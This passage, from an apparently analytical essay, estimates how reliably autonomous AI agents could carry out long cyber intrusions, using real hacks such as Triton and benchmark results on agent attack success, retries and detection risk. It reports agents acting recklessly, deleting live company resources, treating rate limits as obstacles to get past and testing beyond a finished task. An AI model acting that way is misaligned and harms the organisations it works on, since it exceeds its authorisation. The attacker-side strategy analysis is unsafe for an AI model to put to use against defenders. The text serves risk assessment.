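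The gang's record at catching trouble is mixed. In September 2020 the US National Security Agency took over Trickbot, a network of infected computers that Conti used to spread malware. The agency ordered the machines to disconnect from the gang's servers and added millions of fake victims to the gang's database. According to Krebs on Security, Conti's leaders realised within hours that something was seriously wrong. An AI agent would also need to notice quickly when its own records had become unreliable. Repair took the gang longer, and it-sa 365 reports that after disruptions of this kind it needed weeks to infect enough new computers.

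Conti's response to the leak itself was much worse. Synack's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* shows that four days after the leak began, members were still using the compromised chat system to discuss deleting their servers. CCStartup notes that the newest leaked messages were only a day or so old, a sign that the leaker still had access.

Other groups have lost control of their records too. In 2024, internal files leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for government clients. In February 2025, chats leaked from Black Basta, another ransomware group. They ran from September 2023 to September 2024, according to Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*. Attackers also leave their own servers open to the internet, as the people behind Operation Snowball did with a directory of their files. These lapses are serious, but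 chats are a poor source for everyday technical errors, because people write about mistakes that annoy a manager or delay a payment and seldom about a failed login they fixed a minute later.

### Why nobody can compute an error rate

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one, and in the Bangladesh theft it depends heavily on what counts as a chance. All 35 of the original payment orders were faulty, a rate of 100 per cent. One of the 35 corrected orders contained a misspelling, a rate of about 3 per cent. The FBI found at least four attempts to log in to the SWIFT computer, one of which used the wrong victim's name. If there were exactly four, the rate is 25 per cent. Nobody knows how many commands the hackers typed in the preceding year, or how many of those were wrong.

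The sample of campaigns is also skewed, probably towards careless ones, because mistakes are one reason defenders discover an intruder. But investigators miss many errors, because hackers delete their traces, organisations delete old logs, and an intrusion that fails on its first day rarely gets a report.

Suppose that 60 careful teams make 2 mistakes each and 40 careless teams make 12 each, for a true average of 6. If defenders discover a tenth of the careful teams and half of the careless ones, the average among discovered teams is 9.7. If investigators then find only a third of those teams' mistakes, they report an average of 3.2. These figures are invented, but they show that published averages could be well above or well below the true one.

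Waiting doesn't always produce more evidence. In November 2026, Bangladeshi police had still not submitted their report on the 2016 theft, and the court deadline had been postponed for the hundredth time, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026). Red teams are a more promising source, since they could count their own errors as they work.

### Recovery matters more than perfection

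Hacking campaigns can clearly survive many mistakes, even though we don't know the error rate. The Bangladesh hackers mixed up two victims, probably crashed a program and sent 35 unusable payment orders, and they still stole $81 million. When the New York Fed rejected the orders, the hackers learned that something was wrong and had time to fix it. The attackers in Kyiv had no such chance, because their relay tool had a fixed list of wrong addresses and they used it in the middle of an attack that the victim had already noticed.

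An agent can therefore make more mistakes than a human team and still leave fewer unrepaired, if it notices enough of them while it can still repair them. Suppose a human team makes 20 mistakes in a campaign and repairs 85 per cent of them, while an agent makes 40 and repairs 95 per cent. The human team is left with three unrepaired mistakes and the agent with two.

However, famous thefts and blackouts are biased evidence of how often intruders survive mistakes, because a team that lost its access after one mistake would not be famous. The FBI found that the same hackers had broken into a bank in the Philippines with similar malware but had not managed to transfer any money. The known cases show that intruders can survive mistakes, but not how often a single mistake ends an intrusion.

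A good objection to judging a lone agent by what human teams survive is that people recover partly because they work with others. A colleague can read an email before it goes out, the person taking over a shift may ask why last night's login failed, and a manager can call off the operation. Some of this checking appears in the record. Before writing to several Bangladeshi banks in August 2015, the hackers apparently sent two trial emails to an account they controlled. Das and Spicer also report several brief test logins to the SWIFT system in the days before the theft. Public sources contain much less about shift handovers, so the value of handovers to hackers is mostly a guess from other jobs that run around the clock.

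Review also failed to catch serious mistakes, including a missing bank name in all 35 payment orders and the reversed addresses in the relay tool. A harness can also have a second agent check the work, but this is less useful if both agents misunderstand the problem in the same way. For example, if there are 20 mistakes, a human colleague who misses 30 per cent leaves 6, while a second copy of the same model that shares the first one's blind spots and misses 70 per cent leaves 14.

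Judging when to stop is probably the hardest part of a human team's work to replace, and teams vary widely in how well they do it. The SolarWinds attackers removed their back door long before anyone found it. The Bangladesh hackers tried to take nearly a billion dollars in a day from an account that normally sent fewer than two payment orders per working day, which a former Fed employee described to Reuters as "way outside the norm". An agent that never knew when to stop would fall far short of the SolarWinds team, but it might be no worse than the Bangladesh hackers, who got away with $81 million.

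## How fast do small errors add up over a long attack?

An agent that gets 98 per cent of its steps right will finish a ten-step task without a mistake about 82 per cent of the time. Over 300 steps, its chance of making no mistakes is about 0.2 per cent.

The calculation treats a campaign as a chain of n steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before it, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^n. For 300 steps with p = 0.98, that is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. The probability is this low because the agent makes six mistakes on average over 300 steps, and the chain succeeds only if it makes none.

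The Bangladesh hackers made many mistakes and fixed some of them in time, so the formula needs a term for repair. Suppose the agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors. A step then fails permanently only if the agent makes an error, with probability 1 − p, and doesn't fix it, with probability 1 − r. The effective success rate per step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). If p = 0.98 and r = 0.9, that rate is 0.998, and the chance of completing 300 steps without a permanent failure is 0.998^300, or about 55 per cent.

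Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to a chosen level s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(p). The last column below shows this number for s = 0.5.

| Share of errors repaired | Effective success per step | Chance of completing 300 steps | Steps at which the chance reaches 50% |
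|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.2% | 34 |
| 50% | 99% | 5% | 69 |
| 80% | 99.6% | 30% | 173 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 55% | 346 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 74% | 693 |
| 99% | 99.98% | 94% | 3,465 |

Repairing nine mistakes in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. The table also shows why progress on long tasks can look sudden. At 300 steps, an agent that learns to repair half its errors still nearly always fails, so a tester might see almost no change. Raising the repair rate from 80 to 95 per cent takes the agent from usually failing to usually succeeding.

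The formula treats every unrepaired error as fatal, but many steps, such as reconnaissance lookups, can fail without consequence. So n should count only the steps whose failure would end the campaign or permanently close off a route, and nobody knows how many of those a real campaign has.

### Ord's half-life

Steps are also awkward to count, since one agent may do in a single command what another does in five. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford measured a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it, as METR does. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute of work is always the same. Its success rate then falls as 2^(−t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which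 it succeeds half the time. Radioactive decay follows the same law, which is equivalent to p^n with equal slices of time in place of steps.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting through one day's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting through two. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is called its half-life. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third that long, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks about a seventieth that long.

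Northmoor took 60 hours of active operator time. An agent with a half-life of 20 hours would complete that work with probability 2^(−3), or 12.5 per cent. An agent would need a half-life of about 395 hours, more than two months of full-time human work, to complete it nine times in ten.

Ord's constant-hazard curve fits METR's data on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. The fit isn't perfect for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 where a constant hazard predicts 0.32. Humans depart from the curve more clearly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put them far below 20 per cent at 12 hours, yet they were still above it. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but adds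 that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

### When the hazard is not constant

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve, 2^(−(t/h)^k). The extra parameter k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), falls as the task goes on (k < 1), or rises (k > 1). Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

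With k = 0.6, the agent with a 20-hour horizon completes Northmoor's 60 hours 26 per cent of the time, about twice as often as before. It does worse on short tasks, and the longest task it completes 99 per cent of the time shrinks from about 17 minutes to about one. The one-minute figure is uncertain, since METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long.

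*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling hazard is not evidence that an agent still working after two weeks has learned the network, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all campaigns are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 80 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 hours. The agent fails in 29 per cent of campaigns during the first ten hours, in 23 per cent of the remaining ones during the next ten, and in 18 per cent of those still running during the ten after that. The overall hazard falls because the hard campaigns tend to fail sooner, even though the hazard within each campaign stays constant.

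Zhao then proposes using repeated runs of the same task to tell the two explanations apart. If the hazard is constant, succeeding in both of two runs at a ten-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a twenty-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the double success is more likely, doubling the length more than doubles the risk, so the hazard rises within a task, and if it is less likely, the hazard falls.

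Zhao found no model with a clearly falling hazard in METR's data. For the five most capable models in METR's older data set, the hazard seems to rise. In the newer set, the main calculation also suggests a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models, but for none of the ten when Zhao keeps only tasks that METR timed people on and excludes those with estimated times. The result also depends on treating a twenty-hour task as a ten-hour task continued for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. If that assumption is wrong, a rising hazard may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs.

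This objection doesn't affect the 26 per cent figure, which is an average over easy and hard campaigns. But it makes an agent's survival so far weaker evidence that the agent is becoming more competent, because an agent that has lasted two weeks may just have picked an easy network.

The half-life model counts only working time, so it leaves out the risk of being discovered while waiting, which intrusions have and METR's tasks do not. For example, it assigns no risk to the three weeks the attacker spent waiting for Northmoor's billing clerk. With the 0.5 per cent daily chance of accidental discovery from the earlier example, the attacker has about a 41 per cent chance of going undiscovered for 180 days. This lowers the overall chance of success from 12.5 per cent, which covers only the work itself, to about 5 per cent.

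### Three machines in an hour

These curves come mostly from software tasks. The largest set of measurements for hacking comes from *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Peking University. RangeFactory automatically assembles cyber ranges from 239 publicly known vulnerabilities. It generated 1,840 candidate networks and kept the 1,148 in which an agent given instructions for each exploit could complete the whole attack. The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, contains 287 attack paths, each set in networks of four sizes.

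Every path runs through three machines in three layers of a network, and the attacker has to take over each machine to reach the next. Each machine holds a hidden objective, so one run shows how far the agent got. Jiang and colleagues gave each of four models one attempt at every range, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the main test, they told the agent which services each target ran, the vulnerabilities in those services and any credentials it would need, but not how to exploit the vulnerabilities.

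| Model | Reached first machine | Reached second | Reached third | Success per later hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | about 50% | 41.2% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | about 45% | 36.2% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | about 31% | 23.5% | 73% |

The approximate figures come from each model's average progress along the path. The last column gives the average success rate for each of the two hops after entry, calculated as the square root of the ratio of the third figure to the first.

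Jiang and colleagues stress that 24.5 to 47.0 per cent of the runs that took the first machine failed to finish, which they call a "sustained-compromise gap". But such a gap appears whenever later hops can fail, so it doesn't show that agents get worse as they go. If Kimi-K3 had succeeded at every hop at the same rate as at the first, it would have finished 40 per cent of the ranges. It finished 55.7 per cent, and the other three models also finished more than their first-hop success rates imply. Later hops look easier than the first, perhaps because, as in Zhao's argument, the ranges where an agent got in are disproportionately the ones that suit it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of harder exploits from trouble keeping track would require runs that all start from the same foothold.

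The time limit probably caused some of the failures. Agents had one hour, and running out of time counted as a failure. Kimi-K3's median run took 45 minutes. In the largest networks, the median run took about 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, slightly over the limit because the figure includes delays outside the agent's control. Those two models might have done noticeably better with three hours. GPT-5.6-Luna's median run took 27 minutes, so the limit affected it less than its tendency to stop early.

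Success fell steadily as networks grew, even though the path through them stayed the same. Between the smallest networks, with about 7 visible machines, and the largest, with about 50, Kimi-K3's success fell from 60.8 to 50.2 per cent, while its tool calls rose from 104 to 177. The other models' success also fell by about ten points. Jiang and colleagues' deliberately cautious error margins for these drops include zero, but all four models declined at every increase in size, so the effect is probably real. A company of Northmoor's size would have several hundred machines, far beyond the range tested.

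The information the agent had beforehand mattered far more than the size of the network. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with less information, the share of ranges completed fell steeply.

| Information supplied | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry address and goal | 15.4% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a map of the network | 20.1% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
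| The same, plus services, vulnerabilities and credentials | 55.7% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 23.5% |

A real intruder usually starts in conditions close to those in the top row. The map helped only a little, and most of the gain came from knowing where the weaknesses were. These vulnerabilities are public, so naming them may also have let the models use what they had already read about them.

The success rate per hop is lower when the model has less information. When Kimi-K3 had only the address and the goal, it took the first machine in about 46 per cent of its recorded runs, and about two-thirds of those runs then failed before the third machine. This implies a success rate of about 57 per cent per later hop, against 87 per cent with full information. At these rates, an attack along a path of ten machines would have a 21 per cent chance of success with full information and a 0.3 per cent chance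 without it.

Neither figure is a forecast for a real company. Jiang and colleagues discarded every candidate range that their guided agent could not complete, which biases the benchmark towards feasible attacks. The attack paths run in a straight line through containers (lightweight simulated machines), and Jiang and colleagues do not claim to cover Windows domains or cloud accounts. The scoring ignores noise, so an agent could make nine conspicuous failed attempts and lose no points if the tenth worked. An hour is also too short to show whether an agent can follow a plan over days. Longer exercises, such as the simulated company network The Last Ones, come closer to testing this.

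### Long tasks with a known plan

Compounding assumes that a model's step accuracy stays the same however long it works. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task so simple that even small models can do one step of it. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

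All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the models did worse than p^n, the chance of getting n turns right in a row if accuracy stayed at its first-turn level, p.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced parts of the model's history with wrong answers. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes by making more of them. Larger models did better with long histories, but planted errors still made them worse. The effect vanished in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering, possibly because those models worked out each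 turn afresh without referring to their earlier answers.

Reasoning models also went much further in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest sum that each model could get right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the p^n formula, GPT-5 made about one error per 9,750 steps. These models date from 2025 and newer ones probably do better, but even this accuracy makes slips in routine execution a minor concern for campaigns of a few thousand steps.

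In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead corrected errors from outside the model. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, which received only the strategy, the previous move and the disks' current positions.

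For each move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. It discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because the model tended to produce both when its reasoning went wrong. If a single answer is right with probability p and the wrong ones all agree, the voted answer is right with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With k = 3, the system made every move correctly.

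For the agent at Northmoor with p = 0.98, requiring a lead of three votes would raise the chance of completing 300 steps from 0.2 per cent to 99.7 per cent and take about three times as many calls. But the copies must make different mistakes. If every copy makes the same mistake on 1 per cent of steps, voting cannot raise the chance above 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full task, however, some steps had abnormally high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

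Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' tests. Taking a majority vote among several answers from a Gemma model at each turn made it last only slightly longer. A likely reason is that the copies shared a history, including any earlier mistakes, while each of Meyerson's calls started without one. This is a guess, because the models and voting rules also differed.

### Does this carry over to a network?

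In both experiments, unlike in an intrusion, someone knows the right answer to every step, and the model can work it out from the information it has. In the Towers of Hanoi, the rules determine where the disks are after a move, but at Northmoor the attacker has to look to find out what happened after a move, and what it sees can be misleading.

Voting would still catch some mistakes, such as a mistyped address or a badly formed command, because separate copies are unlikely to make the same slip. A careful vote might have caught the missing bank names in the Bangladesh orders if some of the copies had known the format. But if a file server shows an outdated staff list, five copies that read it will agree on the same wrong name. Voting also requires matching answers, and an intruder often has several reasonable next moves. Meyerson and colleagues say that their method covers execution and has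 yet to be extended to steps that require new ideas.

The lesson about history probably carries over better, since agents on more realistic tasks also repeat their own errors. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is loose because it rests on their reading of descriptions of what went wrong. Their remedy of dropping old turns is harder to apply to an intrusion. They could discard everything except the running total because the model needed nothing else, but an intruder may need a fact from notes it discarded weeks earlier.

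Uncertain feedback matters mainly because it lowers r, the share of errors that the agent repairs. An agent may recover from nearly all obvious errors, such as a refused login, but it can't see an alarm on a defender's screen. Suppose that of the six mistakes expected in 300 steps, the agent can see five and repairs 99 per cent of those it sees, but has no sign of the sixth. Its chance of success is about 35 per cent, and repairing every visible mistake would raise that only to 37 per cent. Once an agent handles visible errors well, almost all its remaining risk comes from errors it can't detect, which tests with instant, truthful feedback barely measure.

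### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability P and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^k. Given only an address and a goal, Kimi-K3 completed 15.4 per cent of ranges. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 57 per cent over five attempts and 81 per cent over ten. Even if an agent had only a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts would be about 45 per cent.

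Retrying pieces of a campaign helps far more than restarting all of it. The agent with p = 0.98 gets through 30 steps without an error about 55 per cent of the time. If it can save its position every 30 steps and try each of the ten stretches up to five times, it completes all 300 steps 82 per cent of the time. With five attempts at the whole campaign, it would succeed about 1 per cent of the time.

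Independence is a doubtful assumption here too. The 15.4 per cent could mean that the agent has a modest chance on every range, or that it always solves about one range in six and never solves the others, in which case retrying is useless. Agents seem to fall between these two cases. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all the runs of a model on a task agreed 83 per cent of the time, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60 per cent of the time.

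The other condition is that a failed attempt must not reduce the attacker's chance of succeeding later. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, and each failure has a chance c of ending the campaign, for instance by alerting the defenders, then the chance of eventual success is P / (P + c(1 − P)), even with unlimited attempts.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Eventual success with P = 15.4% |
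|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 100% | 15.4% |

On a test range, c is zero. On a poorly monitored network it may be close to zero, as it apparently was for the attackers in Kyiv who tried one password on more than 100 machines. At a utility with an alert security team, c could be high enough that the first failure matters more than all the later tries.

An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims, so that a failure at one has little effect on the next. If each attempt has a 15.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding against at least one of 20 organisations is about 96 per cent. An unreliable agent is therefore good enough for a criminal who wants money from anyone, but not for an attacker who needs one particular power grid, unless the grid's defenders keep failing to notice the attempts.

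## Which mistakes end an intrusion for good?

Most failures set an attacker back very little. After sending a badly formed command, for example, the attacker can send a corrected one a moment later. An irrecoverable error ends the campaign or permanently closes off a route, usually because someone else controls whatever would need repairing.

### Damage the attacker can't repair

One such mistake is crashing or disrupting a service. Suppose the agent at Northmoor overloads the file server. The server may be running again within minutes, but a technician now has a reason to examine it, which the attacker can't undo. If Northmoor replaces the machine, the attacker also loses the route through it. How much a crash harms the intrusion depends on how the victim explains it. A program crash at Bangladesh Bank in January 2016 didn't prevent the theft eight days later, although it helped the FBI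 afterwards.

Locked accounts and cancelled credentials are another kind of loss that an attacker can't reverse, because only the victim can issue new ones. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) describes an agent that was hunting for flaws under a company's bug-bounty scheme, which pays outsiders to report them. The agent found a working key (a password for programs), then included it in a file it uploaded to the company's own server. The company replaced the key within hours. Such a loss normally closes one route and leaves the others open, so the damage depends on how many routes the attacker has. In CISA's exercise at a federal agency, the team needed a senior administrator to log in before it could fully control the Windows network. If the team had lost that administrator's password, it might have waited months for another.

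Other mistakes are conspicuous enough to bring defenders in, such as a burst of failed logins. The alert is stored on a system that the attacker usually doesn't control and may not know about, so stopping the activity doesn't remove it. Defenders may also watch for days before they act, while the attacker continues without knowing it has been detected.

An attacker can also lose the use of its model. If an agent runs on a commercial model, the company behind it can close the account or train the model to refuse. When Dawson and Wood first tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an intermediary, a content filter stopped 50 of 70 runs before the model took any action, and Claude Opus 5 refused the work altogether. Criminals can steal access instead, but they can lose that too. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes a botnet that made millions of model calls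 on leaked credentials in about 24 hours before someone revoked them.

Losing access to the AI model is probably the easiest kind of loss to survive, because it doesn't alert the victim. Underground shops resell stolen access to models, and an attacker who keeps the agent's notes and logs on its own machines can give them to a different model, though that model may be worse at the job.

### Triton

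The attackers who broke into Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, made the same kind of mistake in June and August 2017 and were discovered only after the second. They were targeting the plant's Triconex controllers, safety devices made by the French company Schneider Electric that automatically shut equipment down when they sense danger. Anyone who controls them can remove the plant's protection before something else goes wrong.

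Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reports that the attackers entered the refinery's network through a badly configured firewall in or before May 2017. Around 29 May they used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation, which brought them closer to the safety controllers. On 2 June their malware, later named Triton, accidentally tripped one controller and halted the refinery.

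E&E News reconstructed the case in 2019 from interviews and unpublished documents. It reports that Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week. The attackers kept their access for another two months and tested their programs several times.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown, as designed, after a validation check between their redundant processors failed. This time the engineers looked beyond the controllers and noticed unusual traffic from the office network to the plant's workstations, two areas the company normally kept apart. A team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 per cent of the company, then found the Triton files. The refinery was down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

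The attackers probably didn't intend the shutdown. FireEye, the security company that Petro Rabigh later hired, concluded with "moderate confidence" in December 2017 that it was inadvertent, according to Security Affairs. The Justice Department, which charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack, attributes two automatic emergency shutdowns to a fault the malware caused. E&E News' sources say the attackers meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment. This is all inference about motive, and some of it comes from anonymous sources, but an accident fits the facts better than a deliberate shutdown. A ten-day stoppage was a small gain for a custom-made tool that the attackers could hardly use in secret again.

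The attackers kept their access for a time after they were discovered. They deleted traces of their tools and found a way to keep getting in when the company changed passwords and added a second login check. Petro Rabigh brought in FireEye because Aramco's team couldn't evict them. The attackers eventually lost the refinery and the secrecy of their tool, but the group remained active. The Justice Department describes unsuccessful attempts on an American company's systems in 2018, and Google Cloud records that in April 2019 FireEye confirmed an intrusion by the same attacker at a second facility.

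FireEye believed the attackers had built and tested the tool in advance, so their testing had missed at least part of the fault. An agent that writes better code would have the same problem wherever its test equipment differs from the real plant's.

The June shutdown also shows that whether an error ends an intrusion can depend on the defenders. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs of the intrusion from before the August shutdown, and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but the attackers clearly went uncaught despite many signs until they shut down the plant a second time.

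### Errors with no second try

Let q be the chance that any one step contains an irrecoverable error. If the steps are independent, the campaign survives n of them with probability (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.5 per cent and n = 300, that is 0.995^300, or about 22 per cent. The formula has the same form as p^n in the earlier calculation, but it needs no repair rate because q counts only errors that the attacker can't repair. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving 300 steps, q could be no higher than about 1 in 2,850.

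An agent that gets 98 per cent of its steps right makes an error on 2 per cent of them, so if q = 0.5 per cent, a quarter of its errors are fatal. Better repair can fix the other three-quarters, but it can't raise the chance of success above 22 per cent.

Retries can even lower that ceiling, since each one is another action that might go wrong. If the agent needs 450 actions to complete its 300 steps, and each action carries the same 0.5 per cent risk, its chance of survival falls to about 10 per cent.

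In a real campaign, the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly across the steps. Changing the program in a safety controller, for example, is much riskier than reading a document the attacker has already copied. Suppose that 280 of the 300 steps carry no risk and the other 20 carry a 7 per cent risk each. The chance of survival is then about 23 per cent, nearly the same as before. An attacker who could reach the goal with only ten risky steps would survive 48 per cent of the time, whereas removing half of the harmless steps would not change the odds. For this kind of error, the agent's judgement about which actions are worth taking could matter more than its accuracy in carrying them out.

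Victims also differ in how closely they watch their networks. If half watch closely (q = 0.9 per cent) and half hardly watch (q = 0.1 per cent), the average q is still 0.5 per cent, but the attacker now survives about 40 per cent of campaigns, and 92 per cent of the survivors are at victims that hardly watch. Using the average q for every victim therefore underestimates attackers' success, and records of successful intrusions provide little evidence about well-defended networks.

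All these values of q are invented. I know of no measurement of q for a real network, and even in tests, researchers have only begun to study how agents behave when monitored.

### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, is the largest public test of this kind. It has two sets of tasks. The first contains 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, of which 18 were previously unknown, 56 were public and 36 were planted by the team. The second contains eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Only 43 of the machines are on an attack path, and the rest are decoys or ordinary services. An agent starts at the edge of a network and has to take over as many machines as it can.

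Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness, three times on each task. They limited each run to two hours, and to 150 steps for a web application or 500 for a network. Without hints, the agent received only an address. With the most hints, it also received the locations and types of the web vulnerabilities, or a map of the network and its specific weaknesses.

| Model | Web, no hints | Web, most hints | Networks, no hints | Networks, most hints | Networks, no hints, any of three runs |
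|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 30.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% | 12.2% |

The first four results columns are averages over three runs. In the last column, a goal counts as reached if any run reached it.

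A map alone hardly helped in the networks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse with one (10.6 per cent, against 15.0 without). Naming the weaknesses helped every model, much as it did in RangeFactory. In the web applications, most of the gain came from telling the agent where to look. GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page but only 11 per cent of those six away. It also found flaws that weren't part of the test, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI.

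Results varied widely between runs. GPT-5.5 found 31 web vulnerabilities over its three attempts, but only 17 of them in more than one. In one network, it failed to exploit a message server with a ready-made tool in one attempt, but took over the machine in another by writing its own exploit. Three attempts therefore achieved much more than one, but Liu and colleagues' software resets the network between runs, which would not happen with a real victim.

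Some of the networks contain honeypots (fake services that exist only to catch intruders), antivirus software, or an agent that plays the defender and reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins. The intruding agents coped well with simple blocking. When antivirus software removed their files, they could alter the files and quickly regain their foothold. They were much worse at avoiding detection, and repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs.

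Liu and colleagues don't count these lapses, so their test gives no value for q. The test also gave the agents little reason to be careful. Their instructions were to "iterate aggressively", and the score counted the machines they took over, so an alert didn't lower it unless a defence then stopped them. A human tester with the same instructions might have been noisy too. Another 12 runs with Claude Opus 4.7 ended because the model refused to continue. Liu and colleagues leave those out of the success rates, although a refusal halfway through would be a loss for an intruder.

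### Tests that score stealth

Dawson and Wood scored discretion directly. They collected 11 incidents in which agents doing real security work found a genuine flaw but behaved recklessly, sometimes by deleting a company's live resources to prove they had access. They turned these into 14 small scenarios, each with a discreet and a reckless solution. Eight models attempted the scenarios under neutral instructions, and a panel of three models judged each of the 771 runs by majority vote.

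The agents solved 43.8 per cent of the runs discreetly and 24.5 per cent recklessly, for a total success rate of 68.4 per cent. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 53.8 per cent of its runs discreetly. About 85 per cent of Trinity Large's solutions were discreet, against 64 per cent for all eight models together, but it solved only 47 of its 115 runs. In one scenario, agents solved 70.4 per cent of the runs, none of them discreetly.

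Dawson and Wood then read eight of the reckless runs closely. In some, the agent met a limit on the rate of its requests and treated it as a problem to solve, without considering that it might be a reason to stop. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol had already completed the task harmlessly but kept testing and tried to change an existing project. It had no rule for deciding when it had done enough, the kind of judgement that separated the SolarWinds team from the Bangladesh hackers. The runs were chosen because the model explained its reasoning, so they can't show how common the problem is.

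If every reckless success alerted a defender, an agent that solved ten such tasks in a row would go unnoticed about 1 per cent of the time. That estimate is far too pessimistic for an attacker, because no defender was watching in these scenarios. The judges also applied the standards of authorised testers, who must avoid harm, and a criminal can break many of those rules without being caught. The three judging models were among the eight models tested, and Dawson and Wood have not yet checked the verdicts against human experts.

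A better test would put a defender in the network and see whether the attacker still succeeds. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) does this by comparing an AI attacker's performance with and without AI defenders. Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) claims that active AI defence cut attackers' success from 100 per cent to 0. The company sells such defences and claims complete prevention only in "multiple configurations", not all of them, so the figure probably shows what a defender can achieve in favourable conditions. The UK's hardest range had no human or AI defenders responding to alerts, and the National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the range's results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

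### When speed matters more than quiet

In practice, a conspicuous mistake harms the attacker only if somebody acts on the alert before the attacker has finished, and an agent can finish sooner than human attackers can. In the model above, such a mistake always ends the campaign.

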